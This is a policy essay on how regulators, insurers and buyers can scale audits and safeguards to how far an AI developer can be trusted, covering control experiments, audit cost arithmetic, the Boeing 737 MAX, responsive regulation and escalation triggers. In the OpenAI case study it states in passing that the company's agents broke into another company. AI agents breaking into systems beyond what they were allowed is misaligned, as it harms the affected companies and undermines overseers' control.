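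Later repetitions found a smaller effect. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007) repeated the version with a minimum of 10 and called their study an unsuccessful replication. In *Hidden Costs of Control*, Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010) reported that the results of three repetitions with 364 people largely conflicted with the original. The published version, *Hidden costs of control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2011), covers four repetitions with 476 people and reaches the milder conclusion that hidden costs exist but are usually too small to outweigh the benefits of control.

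The same researchers also ran the experiment with 228 people who received a flat fee whatever they chose, so the gifts were hypothetical. This time the hidden costs outweighed the benefits. People seem to punish distrust more readily when doing so costs them nothing. A regulator should therefore give less weight to a developer's complaints about distrust than to whether it starts withholding information.

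Laboratory experiments on students are a poor guide to how a company with lawyers and shareholders will behave, and requiring a minimum gift is quite different from checking whether a statement is true. If the law requires an audit of every developer, the audit implies little about any particular one. Scrutiny can also improve candour, since Anthropic found its fourth break-in while preparing records for METR. Bardach and Kagan's warning seems right about inspectors who refuse to listen, but it is a weak argument against inspection.

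### An advantage for large companies

Much of the cost of an inspection is the same whatever the company's size. A small developer, like a large one, has to organise its records, set up a secure room for the auditors and assign staff to answer their questions. Mitch and colleagues list barriers for small firms among the risks of strict security rules. Large developers may welcome rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

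Regulators can reduce this problem by limiting the expensive checks to the developers whose models could do the most harm. The AAL-1 minimum that Brundage and colleagues propose covers only developers of systems no more than a year behind the best available. Their AAL-2 goal could apply only to companies that have, in the past year, produced a system within three months of the state of the art. An exempt company could still cause harm by modifying someone else's model, but testing that model would probably be cheaper and more useful than auditing the whole company.

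Another option is to pay for audits through a levy on revenue. At 0.1%, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would pay $20 million and one with $5 million would pay $5,000. This would also stop developers from paying their auditors directly.

### Power for whoever does the monitoring

The people who monitor developers could be hostile too. Whoever kept a register of AI chips and their users would see which companies were building large models and when they expanded. An official could pass this information to a favoured company or use it to pressure one that had criticised the government. Hoefer warns that location features could also reveal sensitive sites and give hackers a new target. If the system could switch chips off as well as report on them, whoever controlled it could shut down a hospital's computers as well as a rogue developer's.

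A regulator that requires one company's monitoring device in every data centre also takes the risk that the company secretly works for someone else, as Crypto AG did.

Employees and customers also lose some privacy. At AAL-3, auditors have continuous access to internal messages about safety, where employees may also discuss their colleagues or their health. Records of how people use a model can contain customers' private conversations.

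A system that collects hashes or totals reveals less than one that collects the underlying data, and a size threshold can exclude individuals and small laboratories. The law can also require several independent bodies to approve any closer look. If three bodies each have an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, all three will be corrupt only 0.1% of the time. The protection is much weaker if one government appoints the heads of all three, because those chances are then unlikely to be independent. Requiring three approvals also blocks more legitimate requests. If each body independently refuses 5% of them by mistake, about 14% will fail.

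### Less attention for honest mistakes

Qualified auditors are scarce, and when they spend time looking for lies, they have less time to look for mistakes. Brundage and colleagues expect the higher assurance levels to take up more of both the auditors' and the company's capacity. Some of the employees who answer the auditors' questions would otherwise be fixing safety problems.

Suppose an auditor has one week. There is a 50% chance that the developer has made a serious mistake in setting up its tests, and a week of engineering checks would find such a mistake 60% of the time. There is a 10% chance that the developer is concealing something, and a week of investigation would detect the concealment 30% of the time. The engineering checks have a 30% chance of finding a problem, compared with 3% for the investigation. On these invented numbers, the investigation is the better use of the week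 only if a concealed problem would do more than ten times as much harm as a mistake.

The contrast is less sharp in practice because the two kinds of work overlap. An auditor checking the logs for deleted test runs may also notice that a supposedly isolated machine has been contacting the internet.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Trusting a manufacturer too much can do far more harm than inspecting it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has long delegated much of that work to manufacturers, whose employees check designs on its behalf, and it did so for Boeing's 737 MAX.

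Boeing had given the plane new software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor at a time and could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful. The *Seattle Times* reported in March 2019 that the software could move part of the tail more than four times as far as the original safety analysis stated. In a January 2021 agreement with the Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training requirements. As a result, manuals and training materials for American airlines did not mention MCAS.

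False sensor readings set off the software on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the plane, and it carried no passengers in the United States for more than 20 months.

Boeing presumably did not want its planes to crash, so it was not hostile, but it was careless about the design and deceptive on one point. A House committee's 2020 report cites an internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the employees who checked designs for the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure from the company.

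In March 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. In January 2020 Boeing put its costs from the grounding at more than $18 billion. Even leaving aside the deaths, the loss from this one failure would have paid for ten years of full government certification.

That comparison does not prove that the FAA should have done everything itself, because its own engineers might have missed the fault and delegation had also produced many safe aircraft. But for a small fraction of the $1.8 billion, the agency could have kept control of the few systems that could crash the plane. Congress took roughly this approach in December 2020, when it kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over safety-critical features and over which company employees act on the agency's behalf.

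### What better technology can change

Some of these burdens should ease as technology improves. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, better software and settings cut the slowdown on a single chip from 35–39% to under 1%. The overhead of encrypting traffic between chips is harder to reduce, and they describe it as a hardware floor for work that depends heavily on such traffic. Automation could make audits cheaper, although Brundage and colleagues expect that auditors may spend the savings on more computing power as the stakes rise. They also suggest that an AI could summarise material too sensitive for auditors to read, which would expose fewer secrets. The auditors would then have to be sure that the developer had not tampered with the AI.

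Technology does much less to reduce resentment, because managers can feel accused even when an inspection is quick. It also doesn't settle who should be allowed to see the records or order a chip to stop. Cheaper monitoring may even concentrate power further. A government that has to spend millions of dollars to monitor one developer will choose its targets carefully, but if monitoring costs almost nothing, it can monitor every university and start-up with a rack of chips.

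## Choosing the safeguards and deciding when to escalate

Because checks that presume deception cost much more than checks that presume good faith, a regulator, insurer or large buyer has to decide which developers need them. They can do so in five steps, in this order:

1. Estimate the harm if trust in the developer proves misplaced.
2. Grade the developer, and note the worst grade that the evidence makes plausible.
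3. Keep the safeguards against honest mistakes, whatever the grade.
4. Add safeguards that would still work if the developer deserved that worst grade.
5. Restrict or refuse the use if no such safeguard is available.

The harm comes first because it determines how much a given suspicion matters. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a developer is hiding a serious fault. If the fault would cost $1 million, the expected loss is $20,000, which a buyer can probably accept. If it would cost $1 billion, the expected loss is $20 million. The same developer can therefore need light checks on a chatbot that drafts a clinic's appointment letters and heavy ones on a system that sets drug doses. It also matters whether the harm can be undone, since a clinic can correct a wrong letter by sending another but cannot reverse an overdose.

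There is a remote chance that almost any company might be hostile, so the regulator needs a limit on what counts as "plausible". It can ignore any grade that is too unlikely to change the choice of safeguards. If $1 million is at stake, it might be able to ignore every grade worse than carelessness, but if $1 billion is at stake, it should respond to even a slight chance of deception.

The safeguards against honest mistakes stay in place for hostile developers, because they also make mistakes. The table gives a starting point for the last two steps.

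| Worst plausible grade | Safeguards to add | If they are unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Candid and competent | An outsider repeats a sample of the developer's tests | Use the model only where mistakes are cheap |
| Candid but careless | Outside engineers try to break the filters and the test environment | Postpone risky tests and releases |
| Selective in what it reports | The auditor picks the logs to read and the staff to interview | Assume that missing results are bad |
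| Deceptive on particular points | Evidence from chipmakers, cloud providers, employees or a court; surprise tests of the model on sale | Keep the model away from whatever the suspected lie concerns |
| Hostile | Records of all its chips' work that it cannot forge; a search of authentic training data | Refuse the model, or isolate it and give it trivial tasks |

Most of the technology in the bottom row is still a design or a prototype, so for now a regulator that suspects a developer is hostile has to rely mainly on restriction.

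### When a deep audit is worth its price

Every number in the following example is an assumption.

| Assumed input | Ordinary audit | Deep audit |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $0.5 million | $5 million |
| Chance of catching an honest fault | 80% | 90% |
| Chance of catching a concealed fault | 10% | 70% |

Assume also that there is a 20% chance of a serious honest fault, and that finding any serious fault in time saves $100 million. Let *c* be the chance that the developer is concealing a fault.

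The deep audit costs $4.5 million more. It catches an extra 10% of honest faults, which is worth 0.1 × 0.2 × $100 million, or $2 million. It also catches an extra 60% of concealed faults, which is worth 0.6 × *c* × $100 million. The deep audit is therefore the better buy when

$2 million + $60 million × *c* > $4.5 million

or when *c* exceeds about 4%. If finding a fault saves only $50 million, the break-even point rises to about 12%. If it saves $1 billion, the deep audit always pays, because the extra honest faults it catches are worth $20 million by themselves.

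The regulator doesn't need to know *c* exactly. One who can't tell whether *c* is 8% or 15% can still order the deep audit when $100 million is at stake, because both figures are above the break-even point.

"Always" may be too strong, though. Two ordinary audits by firms with no blind spots in common would cost $1 million and catch 96% of honest faults, more than the deep audit does. Compared with those two audits, the deep audit is worth its price at $1 billion only if *c* exceeds about 3%. The answer also depends on the 70% detection rate, which nobody has measured. If a deep audit caught only 40% of concealed faults, the break-even point at $100 million would double to about 8%.

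### Starting with cooperation

The regulator also has to decide how to respond as it learns more about the developer. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) recommend tit for tat, in which the regulator cooperates until the company cheats, then punishes it until it cooperates again. They argue, partly from game theory, that a regulator and a company that deal with each other many times usually both do better by cooperating than by feuding. A regulator that punishes cheating every time also loses only one round to a company that keeps cheating.

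The rest comes largely from Braithwaite's fieldwork in nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies. Many managers wanted to make money but also cared about their patients or obeying the law, and they resented inspectors who assumed the worst. Friendly inspectors also learned more. A mine's safety director might take a friendly inspector aside, describe a danger that head office had refused to pay to fix, and point to the files that proved it.

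Cooperation still depends on a credible threat of punishment. Ayres and Braithwaite propose a pyramid of penalties that runs from persuasion through warning letters, fines and prosecution to suspension and loss of licence. The middle steps matter because a regulator whose only penalty is to take a television station off the air will hardly ever use it. They cite Chester Bowles, who estimated from his experience of American price controls in the Second World War that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would obey if the cheats faced a real risk of punishment. This is one official's impression, but it helps explain why punishing a few companies can keep many others honest.

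Tit for tat does not prevent the first offence. A regulator can tolerate a dirty hospital ward when the inspector will be back next year, but not an offence that could kill thousands of people. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that persuasion fails with a purely profit-seeking company that the regulator meets only once, and that fines do not stop irrational companies, which may have to lose their licences. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, add that a regulator facing a potentially catastrophic risk may have to start near the top of the pyramid.

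Leading AI developers release models several times a year, so a regulator would deal with them often enough to use tit for tat, but it would be harder to find out which of them had cheated. Baldwin and Black describe the same difficulty in English sea fishing, where inspectors could check only a small proportion of vessels and landings. The quota system relied heavily on crews' reports of their own catches, and nobody could determine how many offences went undetected. Tit for tat rewards a skipper who lies well along with one who obeys, because the regulator can't tell them apart.

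The regulator can solve part of this problem by separating checks from penalties. From the first day, it can examine a developer's logs as closely as the possible harm requires, and still respond to the first honest mistake with advice. If a single undetected offence would be catastrophic, the regulator also needs the power to hold a model back until the checks are complete.

Much of the pyramid is missing in the United States. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) noted in July that two federal bodies, the export-control agency BIS and the AI testing centre CAISI, had no mandate to demand reports of AI incidents or to punish anyone for withholding them. Braithwaite (2005) concedes in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economies* that strong penalties also require money and a capable state.

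Cooperation has other drawbacks. Baldwin and Black discuss critics who object that a polite company can receive a light penalty for great damage while a stubborn one receives a heavy penalty for a small offence. Penalties should therefore reflect the harm as well as the company's attitude. A regulator that deals only with companies may also end up serving them. Braithwaite, in *Responsive regulation*, wants to involve outside groups to prevent this. In AI, these might be groups of customers, safety researchers or employees.

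### Principles and rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) discusses how specific a regulator's demands on AI developers should be. A principle might require AI systems to be safe and secure, while a rule might require a particular test under a set protocol. Principles adapt to new technology, but they are expensive to enforce and leave developers unsure what counts as compliance. Rules are clearer, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking.

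Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, closely supervising how developers apply them, and adding rules over time. They rely on seven assumptions, including that many safety practices are immature, that developers are best placed to improve them, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. They also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, which is a reason to supervise them closely. They accept that anyone who disputes these assumptions might prefer more rules.

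A principle lets a selective developer argue that whatever it did was safe. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that even a duty to achieve a particular outcome becomes weaker in practice. Once the regulator publishes guidance, a company that follows it and still fails to achieve the outcome may only have to fix the problem for the future.

A deceptive developer can exploit precise rules too, as Volkswagen's emissions software showed. Ball and Ramakrishnan show that a limit on training compute leaves a lot of room for argument. A company might dispute whether to count the computing that generated artificial training data, or training that failed and had to restart, and could keep a model below the limit by choosing convenient answers. They suggest using a company's annual spending on AI research to decide whether to regulate it. In its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight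 of AI Models* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) also urged the White House to select developers for review instead of individual models.

A reasonable compromise is to set specific rules for the evidence a developer must provide and broader principles for how it makes its models safe. A regulator can already specify which logs a developer must keep, how soon it must report an incident and who may inspect its records. These requirements depend little on how next year's models work. Methods of making a model safe change faster, so principles suit them better until the tests of those methods mature. As trust in a developer falls, the rules on evidence should become stricter.

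### When to escalate and when to relax

A regulator should write down its triggers for escalation before it has to consider a particular company's excuses. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* similarly proposes agreeing in advance on plans for emergency steps such as isolating a network or revoking access. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors should state the assumptions behind their findings, and that a finding should lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds.

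| Event | First response |
|---|---|
| The developer promptly reports its own serious mistake | Check the repair and leave the grade for candour alone |
| Outsiders discover an incident that the developer knew about and had a duty to report | Lower the grade for incident reports and have an auditor search the records |
| The developer refuses agreed access or deletes records | Stop relying on earlier findings and order it to preserve what remains |
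| Chip records and declared training disagree by more than the expected error | Repeat the measurement, then investigate undeclared training |
| A new model is much more capable, or the developer plans to publish its weights | Estimate the harm again before release |
| The company changes its owner, its chief executive or its main source of income | Grade it again |

Some triggers should extend supervision to companies the regulator does not yet cover. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits* proposes starting with a few large developers and adding others when a mid-sized developer demonstrates advanced abilities, someone releases a capable model's weights, or people document misuse.

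Relaxing safeguards also requires evidence. A year without reported problems is weak evidence if nobody could look inside the company, and a clean deep audit is much better. If the audit lowers the chance of concealment from 10% to about 3%, below the 4% break-even point for a deep audit, the next audit can be an ordinary one. But if the developer has a 2% chance each year of starting to conceal something, the chance of concealment rises to about 5% after a year, and another deep audit is worth paying for.

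The regulator can conduct deep audits less often while keeping its right to order one. It should also keep some random checks on every developer it supervises. Baldwin and Black warn that regulators who target inspections at known risks tend to miss new dangers and neglect companies they have ranked as low-risk. A developer that repairs its faults and opens its records should regain its better grade, or it will have little reason to do either.

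### Three developers

An imaginary start-up of twelve people adapts an open model to summarise insurance claims. It publishes its failed tests and answers questions frankly. If finding a serious fault would save its customers $2 million, and the chance of an honest fault is again 20%, an ordinary audit would save an average of $320,000, less than its $500,000 price. The customers would do better to test the model on old claims and have a person check large payments. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes supervisory services that small developers could share, which might make an outside check affordable.

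If the same twelve people began adapting a model to design viruses, they would be just as candid, but the possible harm would be enormous. The regulator should then go back to the first step and might well need a deep audit, funded by public money or an industry levy.

OpenAI in late 2026 is a leading company with a disputed record, because California's lawsuit and the company's argument with three dismissed researchers are both unresolved. Other developers may be in a similar position, since ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that all three leading developers have abandoned or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years. ARI campaigns for federal rules, so it has a reason to stress such failures.

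OpenAI's agents have already broken into another company, and a worse incident could plausibly cost $1 billion. OpenAI's worst plausible grade is at least "selective", and it becomes "deceptive on particular points" if California proves its claims. Better test environments are necessary either way. With this much potential harm, a deep audit is worth paying for even if the chance of concealment is only a few per cent. The auditor should read the complete incident records and choose whom to interview.

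While the dispute is unsettled, a regulator can demand the records that would settle it, such as the full list of incidents and evidence of what managers knew on each date. If the records support OpenAI, its grade should rise. Until then, a bank could reasonably use OpenAI's models to draft documents that its staff check, but should not let the models operate its payment system unsupervised.

A voluntary contract will not bind a company like this if the stakes get high enough. *Who Can Say No?* warns that a laboratory told to stop work that represents years of effort can withdraw from the contract, restructure itself or move the work abroad. The paper calls on investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to insist on supervision, but concludes that only a law will bind unwilling companies. Brundage, in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, favours several independent sources of pressure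 because a company that is not deterred by lawsuits may still care about its insurance premiums. He also argues that an absence of complaints is more reassuring when whistleblowers are strongly protected. By that reasoning, silence from OpenAI's staff has become less reassuring since the dismissals.

Choosing safeguards for a rival state's programme is much harder. The possible harm includes military use, and outsiders may have no evidence to judge how far they can trust the people in charge, so other governments have to plan for hostility. But an accident there could hurt them too, so they still have reason to help the programme avoid honest mistakes, for instance by sharing methods for isolating dangerous tests.

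Chip sales, satellite images and intelligence can show that a large programme exists, but they reveal little about what it is training. Closer checks need the state's consent. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agency that would begin by testing advanced models and later try out inspections of data centres. The paper also proposes an accompanying agreement on advanced chips, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A rival would probably demand equal access, so a government should ask for inspections only if it would accept them in its own laboratories.

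Without such an agreement, a government can only restrict its rival. It can keep the rival's models out of its own power grid and ministries and limit the rival's supply of chips, but neither measure stops a programme that already has enough chips. The pyramid of penalties is also hard to apply between states, because its top level may be force. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* argues that a violent last resort can be counterproductive, citing research in which nonviolent resistance to governments succeeded twice as often as armed struggle. That research concerns people resisting a regime, so it is only loosely relevant to deterrence between states.

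### Rules for the worst developer or for each one

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes thought that lawmakers should write with the "bad man" in mind, because good people behave well anyway. His view has some merit for AI, because a competent deceiver has a clean record and a regulator that waits to identify one may act too late. Applying the same rules to every developer also avoids accusing anyone and gives officials fewer chances to favour their friends. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* calls for compulsory audits by certified outsiders, with serious civil and criminal penalties to deter bad actors.

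Ayres and Braithwaite reject Holmes's view because punishing everyone as a first resort is expensive and alienates people who meant to comply. It would also waste scarce auditors on developers that could do little damage. But if officials fit the rules to each developer, they have to grade it correctly, defend the grade when the developer objects, and avoid being swayed by its charm. A developer can also behave well just long enough to get a better grade.

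Whether deep audits are worth the money depends largely on how many developers need them. If the United States has ten leading developers, a $5 million audit of each would cost $50 million a year, which is small compared with the harm that one of them might do. Auditing a thousand small companies the same way would cost $5 billion, most of it spent on products that could never cause a disaster. It therefore makes sense to assume the worst of the few companies whose models could do catastrophic harm, at least when deciding what inspectors may see. Penalties can still depend on how each company behaves, and smaller developers can have lighter checks until a trigger applies.

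The leading developers may prefer a gentler approach. *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), by Google's head of global affairs, proposes an independent, industry-backed body under federal oversight to set standards and verify voluntary audits. This could raise standards among companies that take part, but a hostile developer can decline the audit.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) instead proposes binding federal standards for a handful of well-resourced developers. The plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. This would force Congress to reconsider rules that had proved too burdensome, but useful rules would also lapse if Congress could not agree in time.
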